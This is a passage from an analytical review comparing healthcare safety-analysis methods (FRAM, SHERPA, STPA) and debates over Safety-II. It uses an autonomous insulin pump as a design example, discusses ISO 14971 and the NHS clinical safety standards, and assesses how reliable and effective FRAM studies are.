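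The two analyses also used very different amounts of data. Four clinicians contributed to the SHERPA analysis, while the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews. Some of the extra context in the FRAM results may simply have come from talking to more people.

The two methods also led to different recommendations. SHERPA's recommendations, such as training and more usable software, were clearly linked to particular risks, which makes them easier to explain to whoever pays for them. FRAM's included shared workspaces and care plans that anticipate complications. Sujan and colleagues think that changes like these affect more of the system but that a project team may lack the authority to make them. They do not conclude that either method is better, and they give no criteria for choosing between them.

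### STPA and the pump's request for more authority

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is harder to contrast with FRAM because it also deals with interactions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed.

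According to Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs*, the method has four steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out the scenarios in which they could lead to a loss. The control structure shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back. For an autonomous infusion pump, a clinician controls the software, the software controls the insulin, and blood readings provide the feedback.

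Suppose the pump has reached its insulin limit, the patient's blood sugar is still high, and the pump requests authority to exceed the limit. The control action is the clinician's approval. *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025), a set of slides, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to this example.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for "approve a higher insulin limit" |
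|---|---|
| Not providing it causes a hazard | Nobody answers, and the blood sugar stays dangerously high |
| Providing it causes a hazard | The high reading came from a sample contaminated with glucose |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The approval arrives when the blood sugar is already falling |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The higher limit remains after staff stop the steroids that made it necessary |

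The analyst then asks how each could happen. An approval might arrive late because the request appears only on the pump's screen and the doctor is on another ward. The designer can then require that the request also go to the doctor's phone. Based on the last row, the designer can also require that the approval expire after a set time unless a clinician renews it.

An analyst using FRAM would make the request an input to "review the request", and the approval a precondition of "exceed the limit". The analyst would ask how staff are likely to review requests on a quiet morning and on a busy night. A nurse might phone a doctor in the operating theatre, get spoken approval and enter it, as nurses in Derby already do with drug orders. After 20 sensible requests, staff may approve the next one without going to the bedside.

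Carlucci and colleagues draw a similar distinction. An STPA analyst looks for control actions that could be unsafe, while a FRAM analyst asks whether normal variation can lead to harm "even if controls work as designed". The two methods overlap more than this suggests. An approval given without looking at the patient would fit the STPA table as a control action that causes a hazard, and a thorough STPA analyst would ask why staff had stopped looking. But an analyst can complete the table without finding out what else the nurse was doing, which is where a FRAM analysis usually begins.

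STPA has a practical advantage for a pump that nobody has built yet, because the analyst can start from the intended design. But it relies on the analyst's judgment no less than FRAM does. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

### Leveson's criticism of Safety-II

Leveson is also the best-known critic of Safety-II. Her *Safety III* (2020) argues that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, is a straw man that "has very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers do. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources from methods that work better. She argues that relying on operators to adapt leads organisations to neglect the design of the system those operators work in.

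In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) argues that existing safety practice in healthcare is not mainly reactive, since hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak. She also finds "things that go right" too vague to define safety. If a hospital cuts staff and increases its profit, something has gone right, but its patients may be less safe. She would instead define safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable, and would look for hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses.

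Her objection to learning from success is harder to answer. When staff skip a step and nothing bad happens, they may conclude that skipping it is safe, although they may only have been lucky. Radiotherapy staff had used the Therac-25 machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and gradual changes in how the operator worked caused it to massively overdose a patient. The objection applies to the Derby infusion study, whose researchers had no way to tell how far a nurse could shorten a double check before it stopped protecting the patient.

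Leveson also objects to the idea that constraining variability necessarily means losing good outcomes. For example, hospitals can remove a dangerous kind of variation by using connectors that physically prevent staff from attaching a feeding tube to a drug line. The main drawback is that these connectors are more expensive and less convenient than universal ones. Hollnagel expresses a similar preference for eliminating risks in his 2013 nuclear report.

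Leveson's criticism of FRAM itself is less convincing. In the 2020 paper, she calls a FRAM model a specification of how a system works and says she knows of no method for analysing one. She compares it to SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s that also shows functions with their inputs, outputs and controls. She is right that the diagram alone does not identify a hazard. But FRAM also involves describing how each output varies and tracing the effects, which is analysis in the ordinary sense. Patriarca and colleagues had also published their Monte Carlo version three years earlier. Leveson says she relied mainly on Hollnagel's two books about Safety-II, which may explain why she did not discuss this work.

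Leveson also cannot see why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they know that already. One of her own cases suggests a reason. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, without problems, but a new surgical procedure required it. Nobody had told the nurse, and everyone involved thought somebody else was giving the drug. An investigator could not have explained the omission without learning what the nurse normally did, although Leveson is right that the investigator also needed to find out what had changed.

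### How defenders of Safety-II respond

The main texts in defence of Safety-II do not answer Leveson point by point. The white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues was published five years before her first critique. It argues that the older approach is no longer enough because the world has become more complex and interactive. Leveson also gives increasing complexity as her reason for replacing older methods with STPA, so this argument does not distinguish the two sides.

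Safety-II's defenders have a clearer answer to the charge that it would displace methods that work. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, reports that Hollnagel does not blame Safety-I practices for holding back progress, and credits them with a huge reduction in risk. But if Safety-II complements Safety-I, as the white paper also states, it is harder to say what Safety-II adds. Leveson finds it puzzling that Hollnagel's 2014 book criticises current practice for 200 pages and then recommends keeping it.

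In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues offer a more useful distinction, between safety through centralised control and "guided adaptability". An organisation using centralised control decides in advance what is safe and tries to get people to comply, while one using guided adaptability helps people adapt safely when conditions change. Guided adaptability answers the complaint that Safety-II leaves everything to the frontline, because the organisation has to provide the guidance.

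The underlying disagreement is about how much designers can anticipate. According to a blog post, Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), Leveson believes engineers have not done their job if a system depends on human adaptation for its safety. Resilience engineers reply that every design is incomplete, so people will always have to fill the gaps. The blogger agrees with both views, which are more compatible than they sound. In 2026, Leveson accepted that people are in the system because they can handle the unexpected, and said that designers must give them timely information and the means to intervene. The manual override proposed for the autonomous pump would meet part of that requirement.

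Neither side has strong evidence that its approach makes patients safer. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2022) finds no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II and related approaches have affected occupational safety. Sujan and colleagues, who use FRAM themselves, worry that hospitals are adopting Safety-II out of enthusiasm and without rigorous evaluation. But they also call the evidence for traditional interventions in healthcare "mixed at best". Leveson points to aviation's falling accident rate, which is impressive but has many causes. In *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) argues that Safety-I should not be dismissed just because hospitals often apply it badly. The same could be said of Safety-II, but its supporters would still need to show what happens when a hospital applies it well.

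More argument seems unlikely to settle this dispute. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, notes that the core arguments in it and two similar disputes have changed remarkably little over the years. A hospital can use FRAM without waiting for an answer, because an analyst can accept most of Leveson's criticism and still want to know how nurses handle a spoken order.

### What safety standards require

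Regulators and health services generally ask for hazards, risks and controls. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to identify known and foreseeable hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. According to the consultancy RegDesk, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of infusion pumps to base their hazard analysis on this standard. The analysis should take account of the particular pump's design, the environment where staff will use it, and reports and complaints about similar devices.

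ISO 14971 does not prescribe one method of analysis, and it does not mention FRAM. Its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971 (2020), describes several techniques, but not FRAM. They include fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, in which the analyst lists how each part could fail.

In England, two NHS standards cover the clinical safety of health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, supervised by a clinician acting as clinical safety officer. The 2018 versions do not name FRAM, so a manufacturer or hospital may use it for part of this work, but a FRAM model alone would not meet the requirements.

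The analyst has to translate FRAM findings into hazard log entries. The earlier noradrenaline example might become the hazard "high-risk drug running without a written prescription". The causes would be a spoken order in an emergency and a doctor called away before writing it down. The effect might be that a covering nurse continues the wrong dose, and the control might be an automatic reminder that goes to another doctor if the first does not respond.

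The log also needs a risk rating, which FRAM in its usual form does not provide. Aven (2022) observes in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Leveson's alternative covers risk only to a limited degree.

### Which method for which task

STPA seems the best starting point for designing a device, because the designer can turn unsafe control actions into requirements before there is anything to observe. SHERPA can then help with the screens and buttons, where a user might select the wrong patient or enter the wrong rate. FRAM requires observation, but it is useful even during design if the designer studies the ward where the device will be used, as the case of spoken orders showed.

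FRAM is the strongest candidate for preparing a ward for new equipment, because the hospital can observe existing work and staff can say which habits depend on the equipment being replaced. The team could then apply SHERPA to the few new steps where a slip would be dangerous, such as entering an override. Starting with FRAM also limits the work, since a SHERPA analysis of everything a nurse does in a shift would be enormous.

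If the immediate task is to produce a hazard log, a method that starts from hazards will be faster than FRAM. Bow-tie analysis is convenient for major hazards because its threats, barriers and consequences translate almost directly into the log's causes, controls and effects. A FRAM model can help the team check whether several entries in the log rely on the same nurse.

In an investigation, the choice of method depends on what happened. If a nurse attached a label to the wrong syringe, the team can begin with the labelling step and the conditions that made the mistake easy. FRAM is more useful when everyone appears to have done their normal work and the patient was still harmed, as in the invented insulin example. Leveson's approach also suits such cases, especially when the investigators suspect that nobody was clearly responsible for a task. The hospital in her medication case used it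 only after the same omission had happened three times.

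## How reliable FRAM studies in healthcare are

Whether FRAM helps a hospital prepare for new equipment depends on how thoroughly analysts apply it and whether their models are right. Luijcks and colleagues examined thoroughness in their 2026 review. They searched seven databases up to December 2025 for peer-reviewed articles in English that applied FRAM to healthcare and included a diagram. Two reviewers then recorded which FRAM steps each of the 68 studies reported and what data supported those steps.

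### How many studies reach resonance

| Part of the analysis | Studies reporting at least one aspect of it |
|---|---|
| Setting the scope | 68 |
| Identifying the functions | 68 |
| Describing how the functions vary | 45 |
| Working out how variations combine | 30 |
| Drawing consequences, such as improvements | 28 |
| All of the above | 20 |

The 20 studies are 29 per cent of the 68, and the standard was lenient, since the reviewers counted a step as reported if a study addressed just one item on their list. Of the 30 studies in the fourth row, 21 mentioned how combined variability could lead to an unexpected outcome, and 17 of those did so by describing how a function influenced the outcome. In one example, staff change a patient's treatment plan when accurate information arrives, which postpones the discharge. This is a delay passing along a coupling, whereas in functional resonance several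 ordinary variations reinforce one another.

Most healthcare studies that use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) do not report an analysis of functional resonance. They can still be useful. Danish clinicians who modelled a transfer guideline discovered that its central meeting was unrealistic just by seeing how much depended on it. But a study's use of FRAM does not mean that anyone looked for dangerous combinations and found none.

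Eight studies made recommendations without reporting how variations combine, and six of those did not describe variability at all. These recommendations may be sensible, but they must be based on something other than the later steps of FRAM.

An earlier review that covered several industries found more studies reporting the later steps. Luijcks and colleagues suggest that healthcare researchers may have less time, know less about resilience and variability, or only want to understand a process. They did not test these explanations. The reviewers could also count only the analysis that articles reported, and some teams may have done more.

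### What the diagrams contain

The 68 studies contain 113 diagrams. The reviewers left out nine because they could not reliably tell which functions the lines connected. The other 104 have an average of 22.7 functions (standard deviation 14.7), so the English infusion model, with 38, is large but not extreme.

Other researchers have proposed limiting healthcare models to 20 functions. Luijcks and colleagues find that their average roughly supports this limit, but an average only shows the size analysts usually choose, which may not be the size that works best. Large models cause problems. Sujan and colleagues, in their 2022 reflection on five healthcare studies, describe a neurosurgery model with 64 functions that soon became overwhelming. Its makers needed a simulation to help interpret it and showed staff simplified extracts. A model with 20 functions is easier to discuss, but a limit may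 lead analysts to leave out a function like "pause the feed", which mattered in the insulin example.

Only 25 of the 104 diagrams include a function performed by technology, and 12 include one performed by an organisation. Healthcare researchers therefore have much more practice describing how the work of nurses and doctors varies than how the behaviour of software does.

Analysts also rarely use the time aspect. An average diagram has about 13 input couplings among its foreground functions but only 1.4 time couplings. Seven studies concluded that time was important, for example because of heavy workloads or medication rounds, without using the time aspect. The aspect is difficult to use partly because "time" can mean a duration, a condition for starting, or the passing of time, and recent guidance allows analysts to enter it as a resource or precondition instead. Luijcks and colleagues ask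 whether FRAM needs the aspect. There is a case for keeping it for clinical AI, because a separate heading reminds analysts to consider how old the software's data may be.

The studies also define variability in conflicting ways, so researchers cannot yet combine their findings to learn, for instance, which parts of drug administration vary most. Luijcks and colleagues recommend using the word "variability" only for performance variability.

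Forty studies (59 per cent) reported validating their diagrams with stakeholders, usually in a workshop or meeting. An earlier review found 81 per cent, but it covered only 16 studies, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. This kind of validation shows that staff recognise the model, but it is less likely to reveal habits they no longer notice, particularly if the researchers built the model from what staff told them. Fifty-five studies used interviews, but only 29 included observation.

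### Whether every study needs every step

Luijcks and colleagues argue that a team that only wants to understand a working process may need only to define the scope and identify the functions. The most common aim, in 39 studies, was to understand a process, its variability or everyday practice. The argument is reasonable for a study that only aims to understand a process, such as one where a ward wants to see who does what when a patient goes home, but a study of variability needs at least one more step.

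A study meant to inform the design of an AI tool usually needs all of them. The designer of the autonomous infusion pump could learn from the functions and couplings that the pump needs access to the record and a manual override. The analyst's description of variability would add that nurses sometimes enter results late, so the designer also has to decide what the software should do with an old result.

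By looking at combinations, the analyst would also find that one scan can both delay a result and interrupt the patient's feed. A designer who stopped before this step might limit the age of the results but not think to connect the pump to the feed. The reviewers' argument therefore holds for making a first list of what the tool must connect to, but not for claiming that the design is safe.

Teams also reuse models. A hospital might map a process for staff training without examining its variability, then give the same diagram to a software supplier two years later. The supplier would need to know that the hospital had skipped that step, which is a good reason to follow the reviewers' advice and state which steps a study left out.

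### Computational and reflexive FRAM

Even a study that reports every step may be hard to judge, because researchers disagree about what a FRAM model is. Sujan and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In computational FRAM, the analyst assumes that the work's functions, couplings and variability can be described reasonably objectively, and may put numbers on the variability. Their example is the neurosurgery study. In reflexive FRAM, the analyst treats each interview as one person's view of the work at one moment and interprets these views to reveal tensions between goals. Their example is the study of the surgical emergency unit.

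The two approaches have different standards for a good model. In the computational approach, a good model is accurate and consistent, and a second analyst studying the same ward should produce a largely similar one. Researchers use shared vocabularies and model-checking software to try to improve agreement between analysts. In the reflexive approach, two analysts can reasonably produce different accounts that are both good. A good account offers insight into the work, and its author explains how personal assumptions and values shaped it. Sujan and colleagues consider neither approach best and see no hard division between them, but they want analysts to say which they are using.

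The distinction is useful, but not every disagreement between analysts is acceptable. Suppose two analysts study infusions on the same ward. One describes the quick double check as a result of short staffing, and the other as a sign of trust between colleagues. Both may be right. But if one reports that nurses can start an infusion without a written prescription and the other that they cannot, at least one is wrong about that ward. Someone may rely on such a statement when designing a pump, so it has to meet the computational standard even if the rest of the study is reflexive.

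Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues (2026), in *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare*, reviewed 33 studies from engineering, human factors and health services research. They found that most did not explain what kind of knowledge they claimed to produce, which makes the studies hard to compare or apply. Most also described the work without developing robust interventions. Four of the six reviewers had co-written the 2022 reflection, so the criticism comes from people who use and promote the method. The reviewers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether stating one's assumptions leads to better analyses.

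### Guidance on trustworthiness

*Establishing Trustworthiness in Health Care Process Modelling* (McGill, McCloskey and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to making FRAM studies more credible with established practices from qualitative research. It uses five criteria: credibility, confirmability, transferability, authenticity and dependability.

To make the findings more credible, the researcher can ask participants to check them, compare several sources of data, observe for a long time, and reflect on how personal background affects the analysis. In an infusion study, the researcher might compare what nurses say about double checks with what an observer sees at the bedside.

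Confirmability means that others can trace the results to the data. The researcher keeps an audit trail, for example from an interview passage to a function, and records decisions, such as why staffing was modelled as a background function. Dependability means that an outsider can inspect how the team carried out the research. Transferability is whether the findings could apply elsewhere, so readers need enough detail about the ward to compare it with their own. Authenticity is how faithfully the study conveys the participants' experience, and the guide recommends vivid writing for this. Vivid writing can also make a weak model more persuasive, so it should not replace the other checks.

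The studies in the review by Luijcks and colleagues followed some of this advice. Eighteen reported that at least two authors had analysed the data independently, and 13 supported their descriptions of functions with quotations.

McGill, McCloskey and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Functional Resonance Analysis Method Model*, give separate advice on choosing participants and on collecting and coding data. Luijcks and colleagues point out that this guide covers only the first two steps of FRAM. Researchers already report those steps most often, and analysts still have little help with combining variability. *FRAM Analysis of Successful Hospital Discharge*, a case study, also notes that there is little guidance on turning a finished model into changes in practice.

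Several researchers want more standardisation. *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM* (Slater) proposes a common reporting tool, and Luijcks and colleagues offer the form they used for their review as a checklist. *FRAMalyse* (Grabbe and Du, 2025) presents open software for measuring the characteristics of a model. This could replace counting couplings by hand, which Luijcks and colleagues admit is prone to error. But neither a checklist nor a count can reveal a function the analyst missed because nobody mentioned it.

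### Whether two analysts would build the same model

The obvious test of reliability would be to have two teams study the same ward separately and compare their models, but a search found no healthcare study that had done this. The nearest evidence comes from a study of fluoride varnish in Scottish dental practices, one of the five that Sujan and colleagues discuss. Two researchers independently matched pieces of data, such as interview excerpts and survey results, to the 33 functions in a model, and agreed in 84 per cent of cases.

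That is good agreement, since two people choosing at random among 33 functions would rarely match. However, both researchers were sorting data into the same model, so the result does not show that they would have identified the same functions or couplings if each had built a model from scratch.

Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, think that different users are unlikely to produce matching models of the same work, and that even one user may not produce the same model twice. This is because FRAM has few rules about how much detail to include, and much depends on the analyst's experience. They consider the usual reliability test, repeating the analysis, inappropriate for FRAM, especially for large models, and recommend combining several sources of data instead.

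This argument is not based on measurement, and its conclusion seems hasty. If repeated analyses of a ward differ, a hospital would want to know by how much, and whether the differences affect the recommendations. Two teams might draw very different diagrams and still both warn that the pump must accept spoken orders. Grabbe and colleagues themselves cite research that tested the reliability of STPA, which also deals with whole systems, so such tests are possible.

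### Whether a FRAM model predicts what happens

Grabbe and colleagues did test prediction, but for driving, not healthcare. They used a FRAM model of overtaking on a country road, with 285 functions, and asked 40 people to overtake a car in a driving simulator. In some runs the car in front braked, accelerated and weaved. In others oncoming traffic drove at 120 kilometres per hour instead of 100.

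The researchers used the couplings to predict which of the driver's functions would change directly as a result, such as judging the speed of the car in front, and which would not. They compared these predictions with driving data and the drivers' own ratings. The table shows the results for the basic scenario, with 20 drivers who were not under time pressure.

| Prediction and result | Car in front drives erratically | Oncoming cars drive faster |
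|---|---|---|
| Expected to change, and did | 22 functions | 5 functions |
| Expected to change, but did not | 1 | 3 |
| Not expected to change, but did | 5 | 4 |
| Not expected to change, and did not | 0 | 3 |
| Correct predictions | 79% | 53% |

Grabbe and colleagues had set 70 per cent as sufficient, so the model passed for the car in front and failed for the oncoming traffic. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because 27 of the 28 functions tested changed. Predicting that every function would change would have been right 96 per cent of the time. The same prediction would also have beaten the model for the oncoming traffic, with 60 per cent. The model was poor at identifying which functions would stay the same, and analysts need to know this to decide which functions they don't need to examine.

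The researchers also replaced the car in front with a truck, added fog and rain, and put half of the drivers under time pressure. Across all these conditions, accuracy ranged from 64 to 79 per cent for the car in front and from 27 to 67 per cent for the oncoming traffic. They concluded that the model's predictive validity was limited and that analysts would have to adapt it whenever conditions changed.

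Drivers in the experiment did not repeat the undisturbed run, so some of the changes may be ordinary differences between one drive and the next. The researchers disturbed only two functions, one at a time. Grabbe and colleagues point out that some functions may change only when several things upstream vary together. FRAM is supposed to reveal those combinations, but the experiment tested individual couplings more than resonance. Grabbe and colleagues recommend this kind of test for improving parts of a model, but advise against relying on it for final decisions about whether a safety-critical design is acceptable.

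I found no comparable test of a clinical FRAM model. Before a new infusion pump is introduced, for example, researchers could record which functions they expect to become late or less precise and which they expect to stay the same, then measure both once the pump is in use. Explaining an incident afterwards is a much easier test, because the analyst already knows the outcome.

### Whether acting on FRAM improves care

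Three of the five studies that Sujan and colleagues discuss have no data on actual improvements. In one of them, on blood samples in four Scottish hospitals, the team proposed seven improvements, and five staff rated how much each might strengthen the system. Staff changes and new priorities prevented the hospitals from fully carrying out or evaluating the plans. The neurosurgery team did follow up its suggestions, but it used the Resilience Analysis Grid, which rates an organisation's ability to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate, and does not measure harm to patients.

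The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of FRAM was a Dutch trial, planned for about 30 wards and described in *Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention, improve patient safety* (Van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021). Researchers would model work-as-imagined and work-as-done for each ward and discuss the differences with its staff. The wards would start at different times, in random order, so that researchers could compare wards that had received the intervention with those still waiting.

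The main outcomes were compliance with safety indicators and nurses' resilience, measured with a questionnaire. Neither outcome measures harm directly. Compliance is also a poor fit for FRAM, because a useful departure from a protocol would count against a ward. The records can also overstate compliance. Nurses generally have to register a double check before they can continue in the electronic record, so the registration rate in most hospitals would be 100 per cent whether or not they had checked properly. The researchers planned to ask staff how often they really did the check.

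Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) report on one part of a trial that the pandemic disrupted. This part dealt with reviewing patients' medication before discharge and covered nine wards in eight hospitals. The wards joined when they had time instead of in random order, and the researchers did not determine the effect on the safety indicators. They also had to abandon the before-and-after comparison of nurses' resilience.

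Eight of the nine wards proposed or made changes. Three had already put one into practice: consulting the pharmacy about complex discharges, agreeing on one procedure for weekends, and having nurses look up delivery times instead of repeatedly phoning the pharmacy. These sensible changes came out of the discussions, and most of the wards' contact persons liked the method. But only one ward completed the written action plan, and nobody knows whether the changes reduced medication errors.

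A search for other trials of FRAM as an intervention found none that measured patient outcomes, but it was not exhaustive. Such a trial would ideally compare FRAM with a simpler method as well as with usual practice. The fluoride varnish researchers concede that just asking dentists what stopped them from applying varnish might have led to similar recommendations. Data collection for the neurosurgery model took 320 person-hours, so a hospital has good reason to ask whether a few interviews would work as well.
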